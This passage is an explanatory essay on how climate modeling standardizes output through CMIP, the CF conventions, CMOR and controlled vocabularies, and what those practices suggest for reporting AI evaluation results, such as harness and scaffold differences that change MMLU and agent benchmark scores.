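# Shared output conventions in climate modeling and standard formats for AI evaluation results

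## Why results with the same name may not be comparable

Climate modeling centers run the same experiments on different models and publish the output under common conventions for file layout, variable names and units. They coordinate this work through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in the mid-1990s. Organizations that test AI models have no such agreed conventions. They publish scores in papers, leaderboards, blog posts and log files, and two scores with the same label often come from different tests.

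Suppose two climate models each output a field named "temperature". One stores monthly averages in kelvin for air two meters above the ground. The other stores six-hourly snapshots in degrees Celsius for the lowest layer of its atmosphere, which is higher up. Subtracting one from the other would give a meaningless result. Real models also use different names for the same quantity. The conversion table for E3SM, a US Earth system model, matches the model's field TREFHT to "tas", CMIP's short name for near-surface air temperature. Example code from CORDEX, a project for regional climate models, matches a field called TEMP2 to the same short name. Even "tas" does not fully specify the data, because one CMIP entry defines it as an average over six hours and another as an average over one.

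The AI case concerns LLaMA 65B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Users of a public leaderboard noticed that the model scored far lower there than in the paper that introduced it. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, the company behind the leaderboard, compares three programs that administer MMLU. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% with one, 48.8% with another and 63.6% with the third, because the programs worded the prompts and determined the model's answers differently. The ranking of models changed too, since Falcon 40B, another language model, beat LLaMA 65B with the program that gave the low score and lost to it with the other two.

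### What a climate model run produces

A climate model divides the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice into a grid of cells and computes, step by step, how heat, water and air move between them. A run may cover a few simulated years or several centuries. For each quantity the modelers chose to save, the run produces one value per cell for each moment or averaging period. Climate modelers call such a quantity, together with its sampling in space and time, a variable. One example is monthly mean air temperature near the surface.

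CMIP is a project of the World Climate Research Programme. It coordinates the design of experiments, which each center runs with its own model, and maintains the shared infrastructure through which outsiders obtain the output. It is also meant to support national and international climate assessments (Dunne, 2025). The current phase, CMIP7, starts with 58 high-priority experiments (Mackallah, Juckes and colleagues, 2026, *CMIP7 Data Request*).

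In *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, Durack, Taylor and colleagues credit model intercomparisons with two advances. Modeling groups agreed to share their output with other researchers, where previously each group and its close collaborators had done most of the analysis. The groups also agreed to follow a defined experimental design, so that a difference in output could point to a difference between models.

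Neither agreement comes with a common file format, and historically the format came later. The first Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which CMIP's founders used as their pattern, was already tightly specified in 1989. Every group simulated the years 1979 to 1988 with the same sea surface temperatures and sea ice, and the organizers recommended one value for the sun's output and one for carbon dioxide. The files were Fortran binary. Contributors' and users' need for uniform formats, variable names and units became clear only after 2000, when CMIP had begun to collect far more data. CMIP3, which the modeling centers endorsed in 2003, was the first phase to use netCDF, a binary file format, with the Climate and Forecast (CF) conventions for describing what a file contains. CMIP still requires both.

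### From a test item to a score

An AI evaluation run is one execution of a test on one model under one set of settings. For example, the MMLU test includes a question about how glucose enters a muscle cell. It has four answer choices, and the correct one is the first, protein transporters called GLUT4.

A language model takes a text prompt and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The harness turns each question into a prompt and the resulting probabilities into a mark. It takes the question from the dataset, writes it out with the options lettered A to D, and usually puts five other questions with their answers in front as examples. After sending this text to the model, it extracts an answer, for instance by taking the most probable of the four letters, and checks it against the key. The MMLU score is essentially the share of questions for which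 the extracted answer matches the key.

If the model has to write out its answer, the tester must also choose the sampling settings: how to draw the tokens, how many attempts the model gets, and whether one success among them is enough. Always taking the most probable token gives much the same text on each attempt, while drawing at random gives varied text. With random drawing, a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens are chosen.

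Elicitation covers all the effort to bring out a model's best performance: the wording of the prompt, the tools, the amount of reasoning, and the token budget. How much of it is fair is open to dispute. Hugging Face considered adopting whichever MMLU program gave the highest average score, to "unlock" as much capability as possible, but this program took only the four permitted answers into account, which may help weaker models too much.

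Many newer tests give the model a job instead of a question. SWE-bench Pro, for example, consists of repairs and additions to real software. For this the model needs a scaffold, code that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop run by the scaffold, which it calls a "harness". At each step the scaffold assembles a prompt from the task, the standing instructions, the list of tools and the history so far. The model replies with a final answer, a tool call or a malformed string, and the scaffold determines which. It runs the tool, handles errors, shortens the history when it grows too long, and eventually stops the loop. The prompt is the model's only input, and the model retains nothing between steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore write a score as B(M, H), a function of both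 the model M and the scaffold H. Published tables commonly name the model but not the scaffold.

The omission can matter a good deal. Zhang and colleagues cite two leaderboard scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro: 45.9% with a standardized scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, the developer's own coding tool. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9-point range across six leading models on the standardized scaffold. The leaderboard is not a controlled experiment, however, so other settings may have changed along with the scaffold. The effect also varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models. The coefficient is 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, where they carry out tasks on websites. The second estimate is very uncertain, with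 an interval of 0.004 to 0.577.

### Format, metadata and protocol

Results with the same name can differ in their file format, their metadata, or the protocol used for the run. The distinction matters because each kind of difference requires a different remedy.

Format is the way contents are arranged, such as in a netCDF file, a JSON file or a table in a PDF. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) presents a shared database of AI evaluation results and counts 31 reporting formats among its sources. Dealing with these differences takes work, sometimes weeks of it, but a correct converter leaves the numbers unchanged.

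Metadata are information stored with data that describes what the data are and how they were made. Units are the simplest example, and AI results have them too. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, is e^(L/N), where L is the total prediction loss and N is the length of the text. Some programs measure N in tokens and others in words. Batzner and colleagues give the example of Llama 2 7B, which has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, with the same L. Readers can convert one figure into the other if they know which unit was used and have both the token and word counts. Readers who don't know the unit could mistake the higher figure for a sign that the model has become much worse.

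Records often omit the settings needed to tell whether two results are comparable. With each of the 31 formats weighted equally, only 23% of the records in the database give the temperature setting, and only 27% name the platform that served the model. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports an older example, in which Google's paper on its Gemini models gave a score of 71.8% on MMLU and outside researchers got 65.22%, both with five example questions in the prompt. Stanford CRFM adds that many model papers give too little information about their prompts for outsiders to recreate them and find the cause of such a gap.

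The protocol is the set of rules for carrying out the run. In climate modeling, it covers the years to simulate and the outside influences to include, such as greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions. In AI testing, it covers the prompt, the scaffold, the sampling settings and the budget. Relabeling results cannot remove a difference in protocol, and arithmetic generally cannot either, so someone has to do the run again.

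Only some of the differences between the two temperature files from the beginning can be corrected after the run. Adding 273.15 converts Celsius to kelvin. Averaging six-hourly values gives approximate monthly means, but the original values can't be recovered from those means. The difference in height has no exact correction, because the temperature gap between the two levels changes with the weather. Labeling the files after the run can't fix this, which is one reason CMIP specifies its variables in advance.

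CMIP3's files followed the CF conventions and were stored in one archive, but its experiment simulating the climate of the twentieth century had no full protocol. The *Supporting Information* to Santer (2009), a study of water vapor over the oceans, tabulates what 15 modeling groups did with 22 models. All the groups used very similar changes in the main greenhouse gases. The design did not prescribe the other influences, so each group chose its own combination, often from different datasets. Twelve of the models included volcanic eruptions and ten did not. The simulations ended at different times between 1999 and 2003. Question marks in the table show where it was uncertain whether a model had included a given influence. A researcher who averaged all 22 models to see how the oceans cooled after an eruption would have mixed models that included the eruption with models that did not, and nothing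 in the layout of the files would have prevented it.

The choice may also have affected which models looked good. Santer ranked the models in six ways by their agreement with observations, and each time at least seven of the top ten included volcanic eruptions. Chance alone would put five or six of them there, and the six rankings share too much data to count as separate tests, so this evidence is suggestive at most. For the average climate and the annual cycle, Santer could not tell whether including eruptions improved the simulations or whether the modeling groups that included them had better models. Similarly, when two AI agents differ in both model and scaffold, it is hard to tell which of the two explains a difference in their results.

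Batzner and colleagues use LLaMA 65B as a worked example for their schema, a machine-readable definition of the fields that a record may or must contain. Both MMLU scores enter the database as valid records, each with its own identifier and a field that names the harness. The maintainers do not decide which score is right. If a third contributor submits a score without naming the harness, the checking software issues a warning, and the database accepts the record and marks the missing information. This is an improvement because readers can see at once why the scores might disagree. But the scores still differ by 14.9 points, and nobody can work out from one score what the other harness would have given.

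An identical protocol does not guarantee identical results either. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same 15 customer-service tasks, with the same configuration and the temperature at zero. The model passed 11 tasks (0.733) in the first run and 13 (0.867) in the second. Climate models also vary chaotically between runs, and the planners of CMIP3 encouraged centers to repeat an experiment several times to measure this variability. The models in Santer's comparison had between one and nine runs each. With only one score from a small test, readers cannot tell whether a difference comes from a change of protocol or from chance, so the record should include the number of runs along with the settings.

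Several kinds of evidence can partly answer how much of climate modeling's solution would carry over to AI testing. The climate standards in use and the software that enforces them show what a convention has to specify. Archive records and user surveys reveal where modelers depart from the rules and what burden the rules impose. For AI, the most direct evidence comes from controlled comparisons, in which testers change one setting, hold the rest fixed and measure how much the score changes. If it changes a lot, the record needs a field for that setting. Schemas already in use show whether such fields exist, and audits of published results show whether anyone fills them in.

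## The CF conventions: how a file states what its numbers mean

A netCDF file holds arrays of numbers, along with attributes, which are short pieces of text that describe the arrays. The format allows any attributes or none. The CF conventions specify which ones to use and how to word them, so that people and programs can tell what each array represents and where each number belongs in space and time. *NetCDF Climate and Forecast (CF) Metadata Conventions* (Eaton, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules of the current version, CF 1.13.

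Here is a made-up header for a file of monthly mean near-surface air temperature from 1850 to 2014. In a real file, the numbers would follow it.

```
dimensions:
  time = 1980 ; lat = 180 ; lon = 360 ; bnds = 2 ;
variables:
  float tas(time, lat, lon) ;
    tas:standard_name = "air_temperature" ;
    tas:units = "K" ;
    tas:units_metadata = "temperature: on_scale" ;
    tas:coordinates = "height" ;
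    tas:cell_methods = "time: mean" ;
    tas:_FillValue = 1.e+20f ;
  double height ;
    height:units = "m" ;
    height:positive = "up" ;
  double time(time) ;
    time:units = "days since 1850-01-01" ;
    time:calendar = "365_day" ;
    time:bounds = "time_bnds" ;
  double time_bnds(time, bnds) ;
  double lat(lat) ;
    lat:units = "degrees_north" ;
    lat:bounds = "lat_bnds" ;
  double lat_bnds(lat, bnds) ;
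  double lon(lon) ;
    lon:units = "degrees_east" ;
    lon:bounds = "lon_bnds" ;
  double lon_bnds(lon, bnds) ;
// global attributes:
  :Conventions = "CF-1.13" ;
  :source = "name and version of the model" ;
```

### Names

The line that begins with "float" declares an array called "tas", with one number for each combination of month, latitude and longitude. The name "tas" comes from CMIP. CF has no list of variable names, so a center could call the array TREFHT or anything else and still comply with CF.

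The standard name, "air_temperature", identifies the physical quantity. A public table lists each standard name with a description and a representative unit. CEDA's *air_temperature*, an entry in the table's online editor, defines the name as the bulk temperature of the air, not the temperature of the surface, or "skin". Ground temperature has its own name, "surface_temperature". The ground can be much hotter than the air above it on a sunny afternoon, so a researcher who compared one model's ground temperature with another's air temperature could find a large difference even if the models agreed.

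A standard name deliberately leaves out details such as height, statistical processing and units. CF Community's *CF 2020 standard names presentation* (2020) assigns these to other attributes. "Air_temperature" therefore fits monthly means at two meters, daily maxima at two meters and temperatures ten kilometers up, and one file could hold all three. CMIP's short names are more specific, with "tas" for air temperature near the surface, "tasmax" for its daily maximum and "ta" for temperature higher in the atmosphere. These codes are quick to type, but a newcomer has to look them up, and they mean nothing to someone who works with weather balloons. A standard name has the same definition for all models and observations.

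### Units, height and time

Because the unit is given as "K", a reader won't mistake kelvin for Celsius. CF would also accept Celsius, because a program can convert any unit that is physically equivalent to the one in the table.

The "units_metadata" line records whether a value is a temperature or a temperature difference, because the two convert differently. A temperature of 2 °C is 275.15 K, but a warming of 2 °C is a warming of 2 K. UDUNITS, the software package that CF relies on for units, treats a plain temperature unit as a point on the scale, so it would convert two degrees of warming into 275.15 K. CF's developers added this attribute only in version 1.11, so readers of older files have to work out from other metadata whether the numbers are temperatures or differences.

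The "coordinates" line links the temperatures to a separate array, "height", which holds the single number 2. The attribute "positive" shows that height increases upward, so the number cannot be a depth. Near-surface temperature is not always given at two meters, and the example from Eaton and colleagues uses 1.5 meters.

The file stores time as a count of days since January 1, 1850. To turn the count into a date, a program also needs to know the calendar, because many climate models use simplified years. Some leave out leap days, and others use twelve months of 30 days. In this file's 365-day calendar, January 1, 2000 is day 54,750. A program that assumed the ordinary calendar would read that number as November 26, 1999, because the ordinary calendar has 36 leap days over those 150 years. If the model had used 360-day years, January 1, 2000 would be day 54,000, and the same mistake would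 put it in November 1997. Researchers comparing the model's monsoon or sea ice with observations would then see a shift in the seasons that the model did not produce.

The bounds give the start and end of each averaging period. For January 1850 they are 0 and 31, and the time value would usually be 15.5, the middle of the month. Without bounds, a time value of 31 could mark the end of a January mean or the start of a February mean. CF does not require a point to lie at the center of its cell, although many programs assume it does. The bounds on latitude and longitude give the edges of each grid cell. Researchers need them to calculate the cell's area, which determines its weight in a global mean.

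### Missing values

The "_FillValue" line gives the number that stands for missing data. Air temperature exists everywhere, so this file may have no missing values, but a file of sea surface temperature has them at every land cell.

Suppose a modeler marks gaps with −999 but does not declare that marker in the file. If 99 cells contain 288 K and one contains −999, a program that averages all 100 will get about 275 K, which is 13 degrees too low but still believable. A very large marker, like the one in the header, makes the mistake easier to notice. CF allows no missing values in coordinate arrays such as "time" and "lat", since a number without a place or date would be useless.

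### Means, maxima and snapshots

The "cell_methods" line shows how the stored numbers were derived from the ones the model computed. Take one location where a model calculates temperatures of 280, 284, 290 and 286 K at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. A center could store any of three numbers for that day:

| Number stored | cell_methods | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K | time: mean | average over the day |
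| 290 K | time: maximum | highest value of the day |
| 280 K | time: point | value at one instant, here midnight |

All three have the same standard name, unit and height. Someone who compared one model's mean with another model's maximum would find a gap of five degrees even if the two models agreed exactly.

AI scores have the same ambiguity. Suppose a model has an independent 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt. Its score on a test is 50% if the tester averages over attempts, but about 99.9% if the tester allows ten attempts per task and counts one success as enough. Both are percentages on the same test, so a record of AI results needs something like "cell_methods" to distinguish them.

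Cell methods can also restrict an average to part of a grid cell. Mackallah and colleagues give the example "time: mean where sea", an average over time that covers only the sea. The word "sea" comes from a controlled vocabulary, a list of permitted values. CF has three such vocabularies: standard names for physical quantities, area types for kinds of surface, and standardized regions for places whose outlines are too complicated to give in latitude and longitude, such as the Atlantic Ocean.

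### What is required and what is optional

CF requires surprisingly few of the lines in the header.

| Attribute | Status in CF 1.13 | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions | required | the file does not comply |
| units | required for any quantity with physical dimensions | the file does not comply |
| units of time, with a reference date | required | the file does not comply |
| positive | required for vertical axes that are not in units of pressure | the file does not comply |
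| calendar | recommended | programs assume the standard calendar |
| standard_name, long_name | optional, but CF strongly recommends at least one | programs may fall back on the variable name |
| units_metadata | strongly recommended for temperatures | readers should assume "unknown" |
| bounds | optional | the extent of the cell is undefined |
| cell_methods | optional | the reader must find out about averaging elsewhere |
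| title, institution, source, history | recommended | the origin of the data may be unclear |

The "long_name" attribute is a free-text description, useful for labeling a plot, and "history" lists what programs have done to the file. Neither has standard wording, so software cannot use them to match quantities.

Much of this leniency comes from COARDS, an older standard from 1995. CF's developers wanted every valid COARDS file to be a valid CF file, and COARDS had no standard names or cell methods. They also think a convention should let data producers describe their data without prescribing what they produce. As a result, CF compliance guarantees rather little. A file of temperatures with no standard name, bounds or cell methods can comply, even though its readers wouldn't know whether 285 K was a mean or a snapshot. CMIP therefore adds requirements, which a software library called CMOR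 helps enforce.

### From five volunteers to committees

Unidata's *A Brief History of CF* (2012) traces the conventions back to the 1989 netCDF user guide, followed by COARDS in 1995 and two sets of conventions in 1999. One was GDT, named after its authors Gregory, Drach and Tett, and the other belonged to the Climate System Model at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). COARDS could describe a regular grid of latitude, longitude, height and time. It could not describe cells or the statistics computed over them, and it had no way to convert the terrain-following vertical levels used in some models into actual heights or pressures. CF added these capabilities. Five volunteers from US and British institutions developed it between 2000 and 2003.

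The first version of the CF conventions (1.0) came out in 2003. *NetCDF Climate and Forecast (CF) Metadata Conventions* (Eaton, Gregory and colleagues, 2003) is dated October 28, 2003 on its title page, and Unidata also gives 2003. Mackallah and colleagues give 2006, perhaps because the governance of the conventions changed that year.

By then, the five original developers could no longer keep up with requests for extensions. All five helped write *Maintaining and Advancing the CF Standard for Earth System Science Community Data* (Lawrence, Drach and colleagues, 2006), a white paper arguing that informal upkeep had become untenable. They worked on CF on top of full-time jobs, and their own interests covered only part of what users needed. Several changes had been agreed on the mailing list but not added to the standard, because for a year or more nobody had time to edit the document. The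 paper warned that users might create their own versions if the delays continued.

Lawrence and colleagues proposed two committees, one for the conventions and one for standard names, each with a paid staff member. A governance panel under the World Climate Research Programme would appoint the members and look for funding, but it would have no special influence on technical content. Anyone could propose a change. The committees would follow the rule "no consensus, no change" as far as possible, and for substantial changes someone would first have to try the new feature in real software. The white paper suggested one month for settling a new name and three months for changing the conventions.

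The software requirement made sense because existing programs could interpret only some of the metadata that CF defined, as participants noted at meetings in 2004 and 2005. An attribute that no program reads can still help a careful person, but modelers gain little from filling it in.

Archives are hard to rewrite, so CF's developers try to keep files from earlier versions valid under later ones. They also avoid adding a second way to do something CF can already do, even when the new way would be better. This makes early design mistakes hard to correct. CF has nevertheless kept growing. The latest release, version 1.13, dates from December 17, 2025, and Eaton, Gregory and colleagues (2026) have since drafted version 1.14.

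### Agreeing on names one at a time

The standard name table grew from about 700 entries in its early days to nearly 4,500 in late 2020, according to a University of Reading blog post. Version 14 had 2,072 entries, according to a University of Reading page on the grammar of the names. People have discussed and approved these names individually.

Small differences in wording are part of the reason. In April 2026 Lars Bärring, one of CF's authors, proposed two names for counts of warm days, which CEDA lists as *number_of_days_with_air_temperature_at_or_above_threshold* and *number_of_days_with_air_temperature_strictly_above_threshold*. With a threshold of 25 °C, a day at exactly 25 °C counts under the first name but not the second. This rarely matters for a model's unrounded output, but observations rounded to whole degrees often equal the threshold, so the two counts can differ noticeably.

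The names follow regular patterns, as the Reading grammar shows, so software could assemble them from approved words. This would be quicker, but it would also allow grammatical names that describe nothing real, which CF's developers call the "green dog" problem.

Under the CF Community's *Rules for Changes to CF Standard Names, Area Types and Standardized Region List Vocabularies*, a proposer opens an issue on GitHub, where anyone can comment. A name that follows an existing pattern may need only a brief discussion. In harder cases, the moderator summarizes the arguments and looks for consensus. If there is none, the moderator can ask the standard names committee for a final vote. The community publishes an updated standard name table every month or two.

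Some terms are hard to settle. The minutes of the CF Community's *2025-12-01 CF Conventions Committee and Standard Names Committee meeting* (2025) describe a search for a term that would cover water in oceans, inland seas, estuaries and lakes. Committee members found "water" too vague and worried that "water body" would make names clumsy.

CMIP's sixth phase, CMIP6, led to 340 new names, a lot for a process that handles each name separately. Mackallah and colleagues report that this put considerable pressure on the moderators. Each group planning a set of experiments had to make its own requests, and sometimes several groups proposed different names for similar quantities. CF had no direct representative within CMIP who could have caught the duplicates early.

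For CMIP7, the team that compiled the list of variables included a representative of CF, who trained the others in the conventions. The team's online tools also linked each proposed variable to the matching proposal for a standard name. The work produced proposals for 103 standard names, five area types and two regions. Mackallah and colleagues credit the new arrangements with helping the team meet a tight schedule.

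The drop from 340 to 103 is weak evidence that the training reduced the number of unnecessary proposals. CMIP7 would have needed fewer new names anyway, because it took most of its variables from CMIP6, where they already had names, and the total number of variables stayed about the same. The better argument for the new arrangements is that they put the people who needed names in touch with the people who approved them.

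They did not solve the staffing problem. Pamment (2014), in *Standard name table update*, told the mailing list about a large backlog of names. The December 2025 minutes again mention a backlog of unanswered proposals and identify a lack of funding as the main bottleneck at CEDA, the British data center that maintains the vocabularies. Lawrence and colleagues described much the same problem 19 years earlier. A shared vocabulary for AI evaluations would probably run into it sooner, since new tests and new ways of running them appear far more often than new physical quantities.

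### What CF leaves open

CMIP, not CF, decides which experiments a center runs and which variables it saves, through its experiment designs and a database of requested variables. CMIP3's twentieth-century files could therefore all follow CF whether or not a model had included volcanic eruptions. Lawrence and colleagues noted in 2006 that CF also lacked the information needed to tell apart two otherwise identical datasets, such as two simulations. The "source" attribute can name the model and its version, but it is optional free text.

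A compliant file can also contain wrong numbers. If a center stores Celsius values and labels them "K", the unit and standard name are both valid, and the file breaks no rule about how to write its metadata. An optional attribute called "actual_range", which gives the lowest and highest values in an array, could expose the error, but only to someone who checks it and knows that no place on Earth has an air temperature of 30 K.

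## CMOR and controlled vocabularies: how software enforces the rules

CMIP requires much more than CF does. *CMOR*, the user guide to the Climate Model Output Rewriter (Doutriaux, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), lists 30 global attributes that CMIP6 required in every file, including the model, the experiment and the license. CF requires only one of them, the version of the conventions. CMIP also fixes the unit, dimensions and averaging of each variable. Programmers at each modeling center would make different mistakes if they typed all this in by hand for hundreds of variables.

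Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) maintains CMOR, a software library that copies most of this information from shared tables. LLNL's *Design Considerations and Overview* describes it as a way to reduce the work of preparing output for intercomparisons, not as a general writer of CF files. Centers store their data in different ways, so each center writes a program that reads its own files and passes the data to CMOR, which writes them in the common form. The center can reuse this procedure with new tables for the next intercomparison.

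Each file that CMOR writes holds one variable from one run. Most researchers want only a few of the many variables, and this lets them download just those.

### One variable, step by step

Suppose a model stores monthly mean air temperature in Celsius under its own name, TEMP2, with latitudes running from north to south. The center wants to publish it as CMIP's "tas". CMOR's table of monthly atmospheric variables has an entry for "tas", and the user guide prints a version from 2016 with these fields, among others:

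| Field | Value for tas | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| standard_name | air_temperature | CF name of the quantity |
| units | K | unit in the finished file |
| dimensions | longitude, latitude, time, height2m | axes of the array, plus a fixed height |
| valid_min and valid_max | 180.6 and 335.1 | lowest and highest acceptable values |
| ok_min_mean_abs and ok_max_mean_abs | 262.4 and 293 | acceptable range for the average over the map, ignoring signs |

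The programmer starts CMOR and chooses how serious an error must be to stop the program. CMOR then reads a file in which the center describes the run, including the names of the institution, model and experiment. This is the only input file that the center may edit. The tables and the lists of permitted values come from CMIP.

Next, the programmer passes the latitudes, longitudes and times to CMOR, along with their units and the bounds of each cell. CMOR reads the height, two meters, from the table and adds it. A center whose model calculates the temperature at 1.5 meters can override that value.

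The programmer then defines the variable by naming the table entry, "tas", and giving the unit of the model's data, Celsius. CMOR collects nearly all the metadata at this step. Finally, the programmer passes the temperatures to CMOR, all at once or in chronological pieces, and closes the file.

As it writes the file, CMOR converts 15 °C to 288.15 K and reorders the latitudes from south to north, as the table requires. If the model dates each monthly mean at the end of the month, CMOR changes the date to the middle of the averaging period, so the time value for a January mean changes from 31 to 15.5. For heat flows, the programmer must declare whether positive numbers mean upward or downward, and CMOR changes the sign if CMIP uses the opposite convention. CMOR records such changes to the data in the "history" attribute, and the file can also keep the model's original name and unit for the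 variable.

CMOR returns an error if it cannot convert the unit, for example if someone passes it a temperature in watts per square meter. It does not allow longitudes that jump from 180 to −170 partway along the axis, and it checks that each time lies within its averaging period. It does not interpolate, so if CMIP requests values at standard pressures and the model uses other levels, the center has to calculate those values before it calls CMOR.

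The limits in the table can expose Celsius values labeled "K", an error that still leaves a file valid under CF. A temperature of 15 would be far below the minimum of 180.6. But LLNL calls these checks rudimentary. Some entries, such as the global average of nitrous oxide, have blank limits, and limits don't help when the wrong numbers are plausible. The table allows ground temperatures from 176.8 to 339.6 K, almost the same range as for air. If a programmer passed ground temperatures to CMOR as "tas", the values would probably fall within the limits, and CMOR would label them "air_temperature".

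The tables can also contain errors. In the guide's entry for "tas", the values of "cell_measures" and "cell_methods" are swapped, so the time average appears under "cell_measures" and the cell areas under "cell_methods". CMOR copies metadata from the table, so an error like this would reach the files of every center that used the table. But one shared error is easier to find and correct than a different error from each center.

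### Names for models, experiments and runs

CMOR also builds the file name from the attributes. A CMIP6 file might have the name `tas_Amon_ACCESS-CM2_historical_r1i1p1f1_gn_185001-201412.nc`, which has seven parts:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| tas | near-surface air temperature |
| Amon | CMOR table for monthly atmospheric variables |
| ACCESS-CM2 | an Australian climate model |
| historical | simulation of the climate since 1850 |
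| r1i1p1f1 | which of the model's runs of this experiment |
| gn | the model's own grid |
| 185001-201412 | January 1850 to December 2014 |

All but the dates also appear as attributes inside the file, so the data remain identifiable if someone renames it.

Taylor, Troussellier and colleagues (2026), in *CMIP7 Global Attributes, Filenames, Directory Path, and CVs*, explain the four numbers in a label such as r1i1p1f1:

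- **r (realization)** separates runs that differ only in their starting state.
- **i (initialization)** is normally 1. Forecasts that start from observations use it for the start date, so i196001 means January 1960.
- **p (physics)** separates slightly different versions of the same model.
- **f (forcing)** separates runs with different outside influences, such as two datasets of volcanic eruptions.

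The difference between runs r1i1p1f1 and r2i1p1f1 shows how much the model's results vary by chance. The difference between r1i1p1f1 and r1i1p1f2 also reflects a change in forcing.

The label does not explain what changed. Each center assigns its own numbers, so f2 can mean different things for different models, and 1 is not necessarily the main version. The explanation goes in an optional free-text attribute called "variant_info", which Taylor and colleagues urge centers to fill in whenever they publish several variants. A researcher repeating Santer's comparison with newer models could see from the labels that two runs of one model had different forcing, but would need the free text or other documentation to find out whether both included volcanic eruptions. Version numbers for AI prompts and scaffolds would have the same weakness, so a record needs the actual settings as well.

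Other attributes identify the parent run, which supplied the starting state. A historical simulation usually branches off from a long control run with constant preindustrial conditions. Its files record the parent's model, experiment and run label, and the time in the control run at which the new simulation began. Researchers can use this information to find the matching years of the control run and subtract any slow drift that the model shows without outside influences. A simulation of the future has the same r number as the historical run it continues, so users can join the two.

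### Why the permitted values come from closed lists

A program that compares text exactly treats "picontrol" and "piControl" as different names, even though people recognize them as the same control experiment. In its notes to the July 2026 release of the data request, the database of requested variables, CMIP reports correcting a list in which every experiment name had lost its capital letters. According to the notes, the controlled vocabulary is the authority on experiment names.

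A closed list also gives each value a definition. In the CMIP6 vocabulary, "6hr" means an average over six hours and "6hrPt" means a snapshot every six hours. If centers could choose their own wording, a reader who saw "six-hourly" would not know whether the data were averages or snapshots.

CMIP sets the lists of experiments and frequencies in advance, while the lists of models and institutions grow as centers register. The entry for the model ACCESS-CM2, for example, gives its institution, its data license, and the grid and version of its atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice components. A center that runs the same model at two resolutions must register two names. CMOR rejects any model that is not on the list, so a center must register a name before it can publish.

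### Files produced without CMOR

CMIP requires the common form but only recommends CMOR, and some centers use other software. The climate model of the Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace (IPSL) in France writes its output through XIOS, a library that can average and regrid data while the model is running. XIOS needs a configuration that specifies each file and its metadata. The program dr2xml generates this configuration from the data request and the center's settings. For example, settings from LMD, the French laboratory that develops IPSL's atmosphere model, select version 1.2.1 of the CMIP7 data request, include variables down to the third priority level and exclude none.

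With XIOS, the output is already in CMIP's form when the run ends, which saves reading and rewriting a huge amount of data. A center that converts its output with CMOR after the run usually still has the original, so it can redo the conversion if it finds a mistake. With XIOS, the center may have to repair the finished files or even repeat the run.

Whichever route a center takes, its files need checking before they enter the Earth System Grid Federation (ESGF), the network of data centers that holds the CMIP archive. For CMIP6, a program called PrePARE did this. According to LLNL, it checked that each file had the required global attributes and that the institution, model and experiment were on the registered lists. It also compared each variable's standard name, unit, description and missing-value marker with the CMOR tables. LLNL recommended a separate program from the University of Reading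 to check compliance with CF.

A checker has to be fast to be useful on an archive of this size. At IPSL's request, LLNL cut the time per check from 2 seconds to 0.1 seconds, which would shorten checking a million files one after another from 23 days to 28 hours. One version of the checker, PrePARE, also had a fault that made it skip files, so a center could not assume its files were correct just because it saw no error message.

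### From Amon.tas to atmos.tas.tavg-h2m-hxy-u.mon.glb

In CMIP6, a variable's full name consisted of its CMOR table and short name, as in "Amon.tas". With about 2,000 variables, the number of tables grew and their names became hard to follow. CMIP points out that "Amon" combined a part of the climate system with a frequency, while "3hr" gave only the frequency. Neither name showed the height of the data or whether the values were averages.

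CMIP's infrastructure panel adopted a new system, called branded variable names, on January 14, 2025. As CMIP (2025) explains, "Amon.tas" became "atmos.tas.tavg-h2m-hxy-u.mon.glb":

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| atmos | atmosphere |
| tas | near-surface air temperature |
| tavg | average over time |
| h2m | two meters above the ground |
| hxy | map of latitude and longitude |
| u | unmasked, so not restricted to land, sea or another surface |
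| mon | monthly |
| glb | whole globe |

The "branded variable" is the middle part, "tas_tavg-h2m-hxy-u", with an underscore in place of the dot. Daily averages, which CMIP6 called "day.tas", have the same branded name, and only the frequency changes. A daily maximum would have "tmax" instead of "tavg". Software can derive these labels from the variable's CF metadata, which makes the names more systematic than those in the old tables.

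The new names exposed at least one duplicate. CMIP6 had hourly near-surface air temperature as both "E1hr.tas" and "AERhr.tas". In the new system, the two names differed only in the first part, "land" or "atmos". The archive's directory path does not include this part, so files for both variables would have gone into the same directory. According to CMIP, the data request now keeps only the "atmos" version.

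A drawback of descriptive names is that correcting the description also changes the name. Three global ocean averages had a list of depth levels by mistake, and removing the levels changed all three names. The name "Amon.tas" would have stayed the same after such a correction because it described so little.

The change in file names is more disruptive. A file of monthly "tas" for 1960 to 1999 from the Canadian model CanESM6 might be named `tas_tavg-h2m-hxy-u_mon_glb_g121_CanESM6-0-MR_historical_r2i1p1f1_196001-199912.nc`. A CMIP6 script that reads the third part as the model name would now get "mon". Taylor and colleagues warn that any code that interprets the old file names "will break" on the new ones. They defend the change as a more robust way to identify files in the long term, and the new names contain all the information in the old ones. The data request gives both names for every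 variable, and a CMIP7 file may include the old name as an attribute.

AI scores sometimes have labels that describe part of the test setup too, such as "5-shot" for a test with five example questions in the prompt. These labels can't distinguish results that differ only in settings the label leaves out. For example, the two conflicting MMLU scores for Gemini were both 5-shot.

### Vocabularies and checks for CMIP7

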